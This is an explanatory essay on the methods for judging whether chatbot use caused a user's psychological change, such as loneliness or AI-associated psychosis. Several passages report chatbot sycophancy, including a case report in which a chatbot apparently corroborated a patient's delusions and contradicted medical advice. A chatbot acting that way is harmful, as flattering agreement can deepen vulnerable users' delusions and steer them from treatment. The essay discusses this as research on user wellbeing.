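# Showing that a chatbot user changed psychologically, and showing that the chatbot caused it

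## Why a measured change is not yet a causal effect

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots, some for company or to think through private matters, and some in severe distress. Users, relatives and clinicians have described people who became calmer or less lonely over months of use, and people who withdrew from their families or became deluded. Each description contains a *measured change*, a difference between a person's psychological state at two times, as recorded by an instrument or an observer. The claim that the chatbot produced the change is a further one, called an *attribution*. Whether it is true depends on what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot, which nobody could observe.

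In a hypothetical example, a user scores 60 on a loneliness scale (higher means lonelier) on the day she installs a chatbot, and 45 eight weeks later. The measured change is −15. But she had moved to a new city just before installing it, and was slowly getting to know people. If her score would have fallen to 48 without the chatbot, then the chatbot's *causal effect* on her loneliness is 45 − 48, or −3. The other 12 points of her improvement would have happened anyway.

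### Potential outcomes

In the notation statisticians use for causal effects, every person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score she would have at eight weeks if she used the chatbot, and Y(0) is the score she would have then if she did not. The effect on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Jerzy Neyman used this notation for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to studies without randomisation, beginning with *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974).

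Only one of the two outcomes can be observed. She installed the chatbot, so the questionnaire measures Y(1), which is 45. Her score without it, 48, is known only because the example stipulates it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and takes a test at the end. Even a careful study cannot observe the score the same child would have got from the standard programme.

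Write B for her score at the start. Adding and subtracting Y(0) splits the measured change in two:

Y(1) − B = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − B]

change = effect + the change that would have occurred anyway

−15 = −3 + (−12)

For every user, the measured change in score equals the chatbot's effect plus the change that would have happened without it. Questionnaires measure only the total. Consider a user whose score fell from 60 to 45, on a scale where lower is better. If her score would have stayed at 60 without the chatbot, the chatbot's effect was the whole −15. If it would have dropped to 40, the effect was +5, meaning the chatbot slowed her recovery even though her score improved.

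Reading the change as the effect assumes that the second bracket is zero. Holland calls the main part of this assumption temporal stability, meaning that the response without the treatment does not depend on when someone measures it. We make this assumption all the time, and often rightly. A person who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes that the switch did it. Holland adds that she might doubt this if the light had been flickering all evening. Loneliness fluctuates a good deal even without treatment. Some of the measured change is also noise in the questionnaire, or regression to the mean, in which people who score at an extreme tend to score nearer the average next time.

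A chatbot can also affect a user whose score does not change. Suppose a second user scores 60 at the start and 60 at the end. If he was in the middle of a divorce and would otherwise have climbed to 70, the chatbot's effect was −10 and it helped him. If he would otherwise have recovered to 48, its effect was +12 and it harmed him. His two scores are the same in either case. So a finding that users did not get worse is no evidence of safety without some idea of how they would have fared without the chatbot.

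### Compared with what

"Without the chatbot" has carried a lot of weight so far, and it is vague. The hours she spent typing would have gone somewhere. Holland insists that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause", and that a phrase like "A causes B" is nearly always short for a comparison with some particular alternative. That alternative is the *comparator*. Here is the same woman with the same final score of 45, against four of them (the numbers are again invented):

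| What she would have done instead | Her score at eight weeks | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 48 | −3 |
| Kept a journal | 45 | 0 |
| Had a weekly call with a volunteer | 38 | +7 |
| Used a chatbot with a colder manner | 50 | −5 |

Each row describes a different effect, and none is the real effect that the others approximate. A person deciding whether to install the chatbot may care about the first row, a charity with a budget for volunteers about the third, and a company choosing between two versions of its product about the last. Two people who disagree about whether chatbots relieve loneliness can both be right if one has the first row in mind and the other has the third.

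The comparator also includes when the exposure starts, how long it lasts and who else has it. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) applies this to social media. Most published trials ask existing users to stop or cut down for a few weeks, whereas the worry about teenagers is that they start young and continue for years while everyone they know does the same. Felton imagines Alice, who over two years has picked up a habit of comparing herself with other people, and Bill, who has never had an account. Quitting for three weeks may do little to change Alice's habit, even if three weeks of use would be enough for Bill to develop it. Quitting could therefore have a small effect where joining has a large one, and a trial of quitting cannot recruit the non-users needed to test the effect of joining.

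Felton's evidence is about social media, so his conclusions do not automatically apply to chatbots, but his distinctions do. A trial that asks users of a companion app to stop for three weeks does not estimate how the app affected them over the previous two years. A trial that changes only individual use can also miss the effects of widespread use. If a user's friends have all begun to confide in chatbots, taking hers away does not restore those friendships. Felton suggests that trials that randomise whole groups, such as schools or towns, may be useful for studying exposures such as widespread access to generative AI.

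### Other explanations for the same numbers

Since nobody can see both outcomes for one person, researchers mostly compare people. They look for an *average* effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over some population, and estimate it from different individuals who did and did not use the chatbot. The difficulty moves with them. Holland shows that if the effect is the same for everyone, the comparison comes apart like this:

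users' average − non-users' average = effect + [users' average had they not used it − non-users' average]

A raw comparison of users and non-users can get even the sign of the effect wrong. Suppose users average 45 on a loneliness scale and non-users 35, but users would have averaged 48 without the chatbot because lonely people are more likely to install one. The groups would then have differed by 48 − 35 = 13 points without the chatbot, so its effect is 10 − 13 = −3. It made users less lonely, although the raw comparison suggests the opposite. Random assignment fixes this because who gets the chatbot doesn't depend on how lonely they would have been without it, so any difference the groups would have had without it is due to chance. Rubin advised randomising whenever possible, but he also thought that using carefully controlled data without randomisation was reasonable and in many cases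 necessary.

*Confounding* is one reason a measured change may not be a causal effect. A confounder influences both chatbot use and the outcome, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose a man's wife dies. Her death makes him lonely and leaves him with long empty evenings, which he spends talking to a chatbot. He will be both lonely and a heavy user, even if the chatbot has no effect on him. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a version of this problem in medicine, where wanting a treatment can itself reflect a person's state of health and so predict how she will do even if she never gets it. Wanting to talk to a chatbot at three in the morning may likewise reflect a person's psychological state and predict how she will do even if she never uses one.

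In *reverse causation*, the psychological state leads to the chatbot use. The case that has drawn the most attention involves psychosis, a syndrome in which a person's sense of reality is seriously distorted, chiefly by delusions or hallucinations. For example, a man in the first days of a psychotic episode might stop sleeping, suspect his neighbours, and spend his nights asking a chatbot about surveillance. His illness began before the chats, but the transcripts are its earliest surviving record, so his family might later conclude that it began with them.

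Psychiatrists have some reason to take this possibility seriously, because delusions incorporated radio, television and satellites as each arrived. People who cannot understand what is happening to them often use current technology to explain it. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, suspect that chatbots add something new because they reply, and their replies can elaborate the belief. They consider it an open question whether the AI triggered the psychotic process, amplified it or was merely drawn into it, and they write that no reported case has established a causal relationship.

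The vocabulary implies more about cause than that evidence supports. Press reports use the term "AI psychosis", which *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a 2026 review, notes is not a formal diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, put "induced" and "associated" psychosis under one label, though only "induced" means that AI caused the psychosis. Even Augustin and colleagues define AI-associated delusions as false beliefs that sustained interaction with an AI has helped to construct, so their definition already includes much of the causal claim. It is better to use *AI-associated psychosis* neutrally, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use, without implying a cause.

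*Selection* concerns who gets counted. Augustin and colleagues point out that the known cases of AI-associated delusions are the ones severe enough to reach a clinic or a newspaper, and that nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively and come to no harm. Collecting more such cases therefore cannot show how often intensive use is followed by delusions. Selection can also make a product look better than it is. A company that surveys the people still using its companion app after six months will hear from few of those whom the app bored or upset, because most of them will have left.

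A change can also follow a chat by coincidence, and with enough users this will happen often. Suppose an illness strikes one person in 10,000 each year at random. Among 800 million weekly users, it would begin in 80,000 a year, or about 1,500 a week, all of whom had recently used a chatbot. Each family could give a true and frightening account of an illness that began soon after chatbot use, even though the chatbot caused none of the cases.

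OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Augustin and colleagues multiply this by more than 800 million weekly users and get about half a million people. With that many people in possible trouble, it matters how ChatGPT responds to them. But the figure doesn't measure ChatGPT's effect on its users, because we don't know how many of the same people would have shown such signs in the same week without it. That could be nearly all of them or considerably fewer.

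### Chatbots in general and this user in particular

Suppose a large, well-run trial has dealt with all of this and found an average effect of −3 on loneliness. We still wouldn't know what the chatbot did to any one participant. Loneliness could have dropped by 3 in everybody, or dropped by 16 in half of them and risen by 10 in the rest, in which case nobody experienced the average effect. If the drop had been 10 instead of 16, the average would be zero, even though the chatbot made half its users lonelier. Holland points out that when effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to the one person you care about, however well you estimate it.

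Courts and epidemiologists distinguish *general causation*, whether an agent can cause a disease, from *specific causation*, whether it caused the disease in a particular person (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011, *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*). For a chatbot, the general claim is that use can cause an outcome in some kind of person. This can be true even if the average effect is zero, as the half-and-half example shows. The specific claim is that use caused the outcome in this person. It requires the general claim to be true, but the general claim is not enough to establish it.

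Dawid and Musio illustrate general and specific causation with a lawsuit. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. The court held that they had not established general causation for daily doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg, and left the question open for 80 mg. It also held that they had not established specific causation in the individual cases selected for closer study, and Pfizer won. Whether the drug could cause diabetes had no single answer across doses, even though its composition was known, and the same problem arises with chatbots. Augustin and colleagues cite a press report of a man of 47, with no previous mental illness, who became deluded over some 300 hours of conversation. We would not learn much about his case from a study of people who chat for ten minutes a day.

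The individual question is much harder, as an example from Dawid and Musio shows. They imagine a woman called Juanita who is thinking about taking the drug. With good data on women like her, her doctor can estimate how likely she is to develop diabetes if she takes it and if she does not. Suppose she then takes 80 mg a day for three years, develops diabetes, and asks whether the drug caused it. She knows that she took the pills and that she has the disease, but not whether one caused the other, and no further blood test will show that. The lonely user is in the same position. She installed the chatbot and her score fell. More questionnaires would measure the fall more precisely, but we still wouldn't know what her score would have been without the chatbot.

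Group studies can help answer some questions about individuals. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) points out that the contrast between *general* and *specific* conflates two distinctions, one between populations and individuals and the other between looking forward and looking back. A therapist who wonders whether a chatbot would help a certain patient next month is asking about an individual, but she is looking forward, so she needs trials on similar patients. Those trials are much less useful to a colleague who wonders whether a chatbot caused a patient's breakdown last month. Expert testimony from epidemiology concerns groups, and *The Probability of Causation* (2017) calls its relevance to any individual case indirect at best. Such data can support a probability that the exposure was the cause, and usually only a range for that probability.

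### Contributing causes

A man's history of mental illness does not settle whether a chatbot caused his psychosis. Yet in nearly every argument about AI-associated psychosis, someone cites such a history as if it refuted the claim that the chatbot was responsible.

*Causes and Conditions*, by the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), gives the standard treatment of such disputes. In its example, experts blame a house fire on an electrical short-circuit. They know that the short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. They also know that it was not sufficient, since the house would not have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. They mean that the short-circuit, the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were together enough to cause the fire, that the other two would not have been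 enough without the short-circuit, and that no other sufficient set of conditions was present that day. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

Suppose a patient has had a manic episode before, has slept badly for a week, and uses a chatbot that agrees with everything he says. Together these three factors bring on a delusion, and any two of them would not have. Each is then a cause in Mackie's sense, and asking whether the AI or the prior illness caused the delusion is like asking whether the short-circuit or the straw caused the house fire. Removing any one factor would have prevented the whole delusion, so each has an effect of 100% and the three effects add up to 300%. No one can therefore divide the blame into percentages on causal grounds alone.

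Several psychiatric accounts propose that a chatbot and a user's existing vulnerability act together. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use the stress-vulnerability model, in which illness arises when stress acts on a predisposition, and treat the chatbot as a new kind of stressor. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that a user's vulnerabilities interact with features of the chatbot such as sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and flatter the user. These accounts are hypotheses. If they are right, we would expect to find a prior illness in many cases that a chatbot helped cause, so finding one does not rule out the chatbot as a contributing cause.

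A second idea from Mackie explains why the two sides so often answer different questions. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" can mean "why did he develop it now, and not earlier?", and then the answer may be a dose of radiation. It can also mean "why did he develop it, when other men exposed to the same radiation did not?" The answer must then be something about him, because all the men had the radiation. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the *causal field*. In the patient's case, a relative asks why he fell ill this spring after ten stable years, and the chatbot is a candidate because it was new. The company asks why he fell ill when millions of other users did not, and the candidate is his history. Both answers can be true at once, as can the rows of the table above.

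A prior condition sometimes displaces the chatbot as a cause, because the condition would have been enough by itself to produce the change. Mackie discusses a barn full of straw that lightning strikes at the same moment as a tramp throws in a burning cigarette. Either one alone would have set the barn on fire, so neither was necessary, and Mackie thinks our ordinary notion of a cause does not deal clearly with the case. A similar problem could arise with the man in his thirties described in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Shah and Morrin attribute the episode to a substance, and report that the chatbot appeared to corroborate his delusions and contradict medical advice.

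If the substance would have produced the episode without the chatbot, the chatbot had no effect on whether he became psychotic. It may still have affected what he believed while he was ill, how firmly he believed it, or how long he resisted treatment. Each is a separate outcome with its own pair of potential values, and the chatbot could have affected one but not another.

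## What before-and-after measurement can establish

The woman in the running example scored 60 on a loneliness scale when she installed a chatbot and 45 eight weeks later. That drop alone does not show that she became less lonely. Questionnaire scores contain error, people answer differently the second time, and someone who signs up for anything at a low point in her life will probably score better later. Careful measurement can account for much of this and establish that she changed, but it cannot show what caused the change.

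### Independent measurement

A measurement of a user's state is independent if it does not rely on the chatbot's signals, on the user's theory of what happened to her, or on a rater who knows about the chatbot use. Any of these can make measurements show a change when the user has not changed.

Suppose a companion app computes a weekly mood score from users' conversations, and the developer releases a more cheerful model halfway through the measurement period. If users pick up the model's tone, their scores will rise even if their moods haven't changed. Or suppose a researcher asks the woman whether the chatbot has made her less lonely. Her answer will reflect what she thinks caused any change as well as how lonely she feels. It would be better to ask how often she felt left out this week, though if she is convinced that the app helped her, that belief may affect this answer too. Raters'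 beliefs can also affect their scores. A psychiatrist who knows that her patient spends his nights with a chatbot might score an odd remark as a delusion when she would have attributed it to tiredness in someone else.

None of the usual instruments is fully independent:

| Measurement | What it is good for | How it can depend on the chatbot or on beliefs about it |
|---|---|---|
| Validated questionnaire | The same fixed questions each time, with a known amount of error | The user may guess what the researchers hope to find, or her standards may shift |
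| Rating by a clinician who does not know about the chatbot use | Signs that the patient does not notice or admit | The patient may mention the chatbot in the interview |
| Report from a relative | Daily life, including the months before anyone was studying it | Relatives often know about the chatbot and may already blame or credit it |
| Behavioural records, such as sleep, phone calls or days at work | Counts that need nobody's opinion | Time spent chatting can itself change the count, as when late-night use shortens sleep |
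| Automated classifier of chat text | Millions of conversations, cheaply | Its raw material is the conversation with the chatbot |

Researchers validate a questionnaire by checking its scores against other evidence of the state they want to measure. Two validated questionnaires can still disagree. In *Clinical Significance*, Jacobson and Truax (1991) scored couples before and after marital therapy on two scales of marital satisfaction. On one scale, 33% of 30 couples counted as recovered, and on the other, 42% of the 26 couples with data did. Some couples recovered on only one scale.

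A clinician who rates a patient without knowing about the chatbot use is *blinded*. Whoever treats the patient needs to know about it, so someone else has to do the rating, perhaps from a recording edited to remove mentions of the chatbot. Blinding is worth the effort when the outcome is a matter of judgement, as delusions often are. But if a blinded clinician finds a man well in March and deluded in June, this is good evidence that he changed but doesn't show what caused the change.

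### Whether the change is larger than the error

A person who answers the same questionnaire twice will usually get slightly different scores, even if nothing has happened in between. Jacobson and Truax proposed a *reliable change index* to show whether a change is too large to be explained by this measurement error.

The index treats every score as a true score plus random error. The retest reliability, r, is the correlation between the scores that a group of people get on two occasions when nothing should have changed. If r is 0.85, then 85% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between people and 15% is error. The error in one score therefore has a variance of SD² × (1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of scores in the population. A change score contains two such errors, one from each occasion. If they are independent their variances add up to 2 × SD² × (1 − r), and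 the square root of this is the standard error of the difference:

standard error of the difference = SD × √(2(1 − r))

reliable change index = (x₂ − x₁) / (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

Here x₁ is the first score and x₂ the second. If the true score has not moved, the index will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. Suppose the loneliness scale has a standard deviation of 10 and a retest reliability of 0.85:

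standard error of the difference = 10 × √0.30 = 5.48

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × 5.48 = 10.7 points

her index = (45 − 60) / 5.48 = −2.74

Her 15-point drop exceeds the 10.7-point threshold, so it is reliable. On a scale with a retest reliability of 0.70, the threshold would be 15.2 points, and the same drop could be due to measurement error.

A reliable change can still leave someone badly off. In Jacobson and Truax's worked example, a patient rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale where higher is better, which gives a reliable change index of 3.16. But patients average 40 on that scale and healthy people average 60, so he is still closer to the patient average. Jacobson and Truax therefore call a change clinically significant only if the person also crosses a cutoff, such as the midpoint of 50.

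With a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 of every 1,000 users whose loneliness has not changed will pass the threshold by chance, half of them in each direction. A company could take its testimonials from the 25 or so who "improved" and report their scores truthfully, even though every improvement was noise. If researchers estimated r by retesting people after two weeks, the threshold also allows only for ordinary fluctuation over two weeks, and loneliness may fluctuate more over eight.

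The index supports the claim that she changed, but not that the chatbot caused the change, because it is calculated only from her two scores and two properties of the scale. The same scores would have produced −2.74 even if she had never installed a chatbot.

### Regression to the mean

The formula treats her first score of 60 as no more likely to be too high than too low. For an extreme score that is wrong. If the population averages 40, there are more people with a true score of 57 who happened to score 60 than people with a true score of 63 who did. So a score of 60 is probably a bit too high. Jacobson and Truax give the standard correction, which pulls the observed score towards the population mean M:

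estimated true score = r × x₁ + (1 − r) × M

0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 57

The error on the retest will average zero, so her expected retest score is also 57. Three points of her 15-point drop are therefore expected even if nothing changed her. The other 12 are hard to attribute to chance. If scores follow a normal distribution, people who first score 60 will average about 57 on the retest, with a standard deviation of about 5.3, so her 45 is about 2.3 standard deviations below the expected score.

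In this example, regression to the mean accounts for part of the change but not all of it. It also weakens the case that the chatbot caused the change, because anyone who takes 60 as the score she would have had without the chatbot is ignoring the fall of about 3 points expected from regression alone. We stipulated earlier that her score would have fallen by 12 points without the chatbot. Regression accounts for about 3 of those points, and the people she was getting to know account for the other 9.

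The correction for regression to the mean depends on which population she belongs to. If people who have just moved to a new city average 55 on the scale, her expected retest score is 59.25, and regression explains less than a point of the change. The right mean for people who install companion apps is hard to know, so the correction is rough.

Loneliness itself rises and falls, even when it is measured without error. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* points out that people usually seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so even a useless treatment will tend to precede a recovery. Similarly, someone who downloads a companion app on the worst night of her year will tend to be less lonely afterwards. That change is real, but the app may not have caused it.

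Selecting people by their first score makes the problem worse, as *Regression to the mean* (2005) notes. Suppose a company reports results only for its loneliest users, those who scored 70 at sign-up. With the figures above, their average should drop to 65.5 without any help, so the company could advertise a 4.5-point improvement even if its product had no effect.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week trial in which people used ChatGPT daily. Participants who socialised least at the start tended to socialise more by the end, and those who socialised most tended to socialise less. Starting scores and changes were negatively correlated on all four of the trial's main outcomes, and Phang and colleagues note that regression to the mean may explain this. The pattern therefore does not by itself show that ChatGPT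 draws isolated people out or makes sociable people withdraw.

### Answering the same questions again

Symptom scores often fall between screening and the start of treatment. *Not just spontaneous remission*, a review of this effect, suggests several reasons besides regression to the mean. Patients may exaggerate at screening because they want help. The screening questions may also make them more aware of their symptoms, so that they over-report at first. Someone who signs up for a study of chatbots and loneliness could over-report for either reason.

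Researchers use the term *initial elevation* for the general pattern in which people report more of something the first time they are asked, for no apparent reason. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes four studies that found small to medium effects for negative feelings and other internal states, and a study of several thousand college students that found a strong effect. It also notes some contrary evidence. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* also found that people's answers on the first day differed from those a week later, where nobody had expected a difference.

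By contrast, *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* had people report their feelings intensively for seven days and found no systematic drift in either direction. So we cannot subtract a standard amount from every first score. It is safer to give the questionnaire two or three times before the chatbot use begins. If scores are already falling during this period, the chatbot did not cause that part of the fall.

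Repeated testing can undermine either claim. If the woman overstated her loneliness on the first day and reported it accurately later, her score fell without any change in her loneliness. If answering questions about loneliness every week prompted her to ring her sister, she really did become less lonely, but the questionnaire caused some of the improvement that she might attribute to the chatbot.

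### When the same answer means something else

A questionnaire can also mislead when the person's standard for judging themselves has changed. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 evaluation by Howard and colleagues of a programme intended to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the programme was beneficial. Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants had learned what dogmatism looks like and were judging themselves more strictly. The researchers called this change in standard *response shift*.

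Later work distinguishes three forms of response shift, set out in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*. In recalibration, people's internal standards change, so that a week they would once have called very lonely now seems fairly ordinary. In reprioritisation, they give different weight to the parts of a concept, and may now care more about one close friend than about a busy weekend. In reconceptualisation, they change their minds about what the concept means.

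*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* uses an invented conversation to show how much recalibration can matter. A patient called Bill rates his pain as 8 out of 10 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards, but he is still in discomfort. When he compares the two ratings, he decides that the 5 is right but the 8 should have been a 6, which reduces his improvement from 3 points to 1.

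Chatbots could plausibly cause response shifts. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* lists psychoeducation (teaching patients about their condition) among the things that may alter how patients answer symptom questions, and many users ask chatbots to explain their feelings. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells the woman that most people feel left out now and then, and she starts ticking "sometimes" instead of "often". Her score drops even though she feels left out as much as before.

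If a chatbot changes how someone uses a loneliness scale, a change in her score is weaker evidence that her loneliness changed. A control group does not solve this problem, because a trial comparing users with non-users would find a real effect of the chatbot on scores. The researchers might then mistake an effect on how people use the scale for an effect on loneliness.

Howard and colleagues' remedy was the *then-test*. After the second questionnaire, the researcher asks the person to rate again how she was at the start, using her present standards. If the woman now gives her earlier self 54 instead of 60, her improvement is 9 points instead of 15. But she has to remember how she felt eight weeks ago, knowing what she has done since. If she believes that the chatbot helped, she may remember having been lonelier than she was. The then-test removes the bias caused by changed standards, but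 it lets the user's beliefs about what happened affect the result, which an independent measurement should prevent.

With data from many people, statisticians can look for the problem without asking anyone to remember. They test for *measurement invariance over time*, which holds if the relation between the underlying state and the answers is the same on each occasion. They check first whether the questions still fall into the same clusters, such as low mood and bodily symptoms of depression, then whether each question is as strongly related to its cluster as before, and then whether people at the same level of depression still give the same answers on average. A comparison of average scores over time is valid only if all three hold.

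A scale does not always measure the same thing each time it is used, and the first measurement seems to cause particular trouble. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire in a German sample* tested a widely used depression scale. Invariance held across the assessments at 2, 4, 6 and 12 months, but when the baseline was included, only the clusters of related questions stayed the same. This is a problem for before-and-after comparisons, which all use the baseline. *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* found something similar in adolescents in hospital. On a standard self-rating scale, the questions formed the same clusters over time, but how strongly they related to those clusters changed. On the clinicians' scale, even the clusters changed over the first few assessments, so having a clinician do the rating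 does not guarantee a fixed standard.

Schlechter, Ford and Neufeld (2022), in *The Eight-Item Center for Epidemiological Studies Depression Scale*, found that a short depression scale did stay invariant across nine waves of a survey of people over 50 in England, which began with 11,391 members. Those people were living their ordinary lives, whereas the adolescents were in treatment, and treatment may have changed how they read the questions. If so, a long series of intimate conversations with a chatbot could also change how users read them.

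Researchers could test more often whether a questionnaire measures the same thing each time people take it, a property called invariance over time. *Time and gender measurement invariance in the modified Calderon depression scale* cites a meta-analysis of changes in depression in which only 2 of 17 studies had tested for it. Passing the test makes it more reasonable to compare a group's average in March with its average in June, but one person's standards for answering may have changed even if the group's did not.

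### Signals from chat logs

Companies have records of what users typed and may try to infer users' psychological states from them. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The 0.07% figure is an estimate of how common a state is in a given week. It can't show that any user changed, or that ChatGPT had an effect. To find a change, we would need to measure the same people twice. If the figure were 0.07% again a week later, the same users might still be ill, or they might all have recovered while an equal number of others fell ill.

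The figure is uncertain even as a measure of how common the state is. OpenAI explains that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can make up much of the total. In a million users, 0.07% is 700 people. If the system wrongly flagged just one unaffected user in 2,000, about 500 of the 700 would be false alarms. Missed cases would make the figure too low, and OpenAI's post doesn't give a rate for either kind of error. OpenAI also warns that later figures may not be comparable, because the categories and the tools will change, so a lower figure next year wouldn't be enough to show that users were doing better.

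Other numbers in the post describe the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% in challenging conversations about mental health. The update may well have helped users, but knowing that would require measuring the users themselves.

Phang and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, checked their text classifiers against what users reported. Each of the 25 classifiers is a prompt that instructs a language model to look for a particular emotional cue and answer yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers cover a whole conversation and look for themes such as loneliness or dependence. The other 20 look for narrower cues, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot using a pet name, and run only if a relevant broad classifier has returned yes.

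The survey drew 4,076 responses, but the comparison covered only the roughly 400 respondents who were heavy users and held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers in a larger share of their conversations. They expressed affection and sought support more often.

This is decent evidence that the classifiers pick up how groups of users relate to ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence about their psychological states, because the survey mostly asked what people thought of ChatGPT. One item asked whether using ChatGPT had increased or decreased their desire to interact with other people, but anyone who reported a change also had to attribute it to ChatGPT. The four-week trial allowed a more direct check, since participants had filled in psychological questionnaires beforehand. Those who had scored as lonelier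 triggered the classifiers more, and those who had scored as more sociable triggered them less. Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use, although two of the five broad classifiers are supposed to detect these.

A classifier that works for groups can be too erratic for individuals. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three language models, all since superseded, repeatedly assess callers' states from the same call-centre conversations. Only 31 of 213 metrics met their reliability criteria. Some of the others were stable when averaged over many conversations, but their scores for single conversations were unreliable. Under the reliable change formula, a reliability of 0.5 makes the standard error of the difference equal to the scale's standard deviation, so one user would have to move by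 almost two standard deviations before we could rule out noise.

Long conversations create another false signal. In the main analysis by Phang and colleagues, a single message that triggers a narrow classifier is enough to flag the whole conversation. A classifier that misfires on 1% of messages would wrongly flag about 10% of conversations with 10 messages and 63% of conversations with 100. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), real conversations often run to tens or hundreds of rounds. A user whose chats grow longer over the months could therefore seem increasingly distressed while her state stays the same.

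Phang and colleagues tried a correction. They asked how likely it would be to find at least one flagged message in a random sample of K messages from the conversation. If a conversation has N messages and the classifier flags m of them, the adjusted score is:

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages out of N. With one flagged message in 100 and a sample of 10, the score is 0.1, whereas the simple rule would give 1. After the correction, the heaviest users in the trial scored relatively lower than before, but heavier users still generally showed more emotional cues.

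The chatbot's own words can also affect the measurement. Several of the classifiers are applied to its messages, and a version of ChatGPT instructed to be warm and expressive triggered those classifiers more often than one instructed to be formal. The users' messages did not show the same difference, but someone who pooled them with the chatbot's might still conclude that the warm version had made its users more emotional.

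*User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) ran stress and sentiment classifiers on the beginning, middle and end of each conversation, but treated the results only as support for what users had reported on questionnaires. This limited use seems reasonable, especially since people often end a conversation by saying thank you, which may register as an improvement in mood.

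Phang and colleagues also followed individual heavy users over time, fitting a line to the share of each user's daily conversations that triggered a given classifier. Most lines were flat or fell, and a minority rose. Users entered this group on a day when they ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's voice mode. That day was probably a peak for many of them, so regression to the mean may account for some of the falls. Phang and colleagues write that they lacked the information to tell whether increases in users' emotional cues were caused by ChatGPT's behaviour or by something else, such as an event in the user's life.

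## Randomised trials that compare a chatbot with something else

A randomised trial can separate a chatbot's effect on a group of users, though not on each individual, from the effects of everything else in their lives. Researchers recruit people, randomly choose which of them get the chatbot, and measure everyone at the end. The people who don't get it also move house, recover from bad weeks and answer the same questionnaire twice, so their scores show roughly how the chatbot group would have scored without it.

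### Why chance makes the groups comparable

Suppose four people join a trial, and suppose we could see both potential outcomes for each of them. These are invented loneliness scores after eight weeks, where higher means lonelier:

| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Ben | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| Cal | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Dee | 30 | 26 | −4 |

The average effect is −3. Real researchers see only one score per person, so they give the chatbot to two people and compare that pair's average with the average of the other two. There are six ways to pick the pair:

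| Who gets the chatbot | Their average | Average of the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 49 | 35 | +14 |
| Ana and Cal | 47 | 40 | +7 |
| Ana and Dee | 38 | 45 | −7 |
| Ben and Cal | 46 | 45 | +1 |
| Ben and Dee | 37 | 50 | −13 |
| Cal and Dee | 35 | 55 | −20 |

No single row gives the right answer, but the six differences average exactly −3, because everyone gets the chatbot in three rows and goes without it in the other three, so each person's two scores count equally. If chance picks the row, the result is right on average, whatever made Ana lonelier than Dee, and the researchers don't have to measure that cause or even think of it. But if people choose for themselves, and the two loneliest install the app, the result is +14 however often researchers repeat the study.

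A single trial can still be unlucky, and larger groups make bad luck less likely. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the difference between two groups of n people is:

10 × √(2/n)

With 100 people in each group, the standard error is 1.4 points, so about 95% of such trials give an estimate within 2.8 points of the true average effect. With 1,000 in each group, about 95% give an estimate within 0.9 points.

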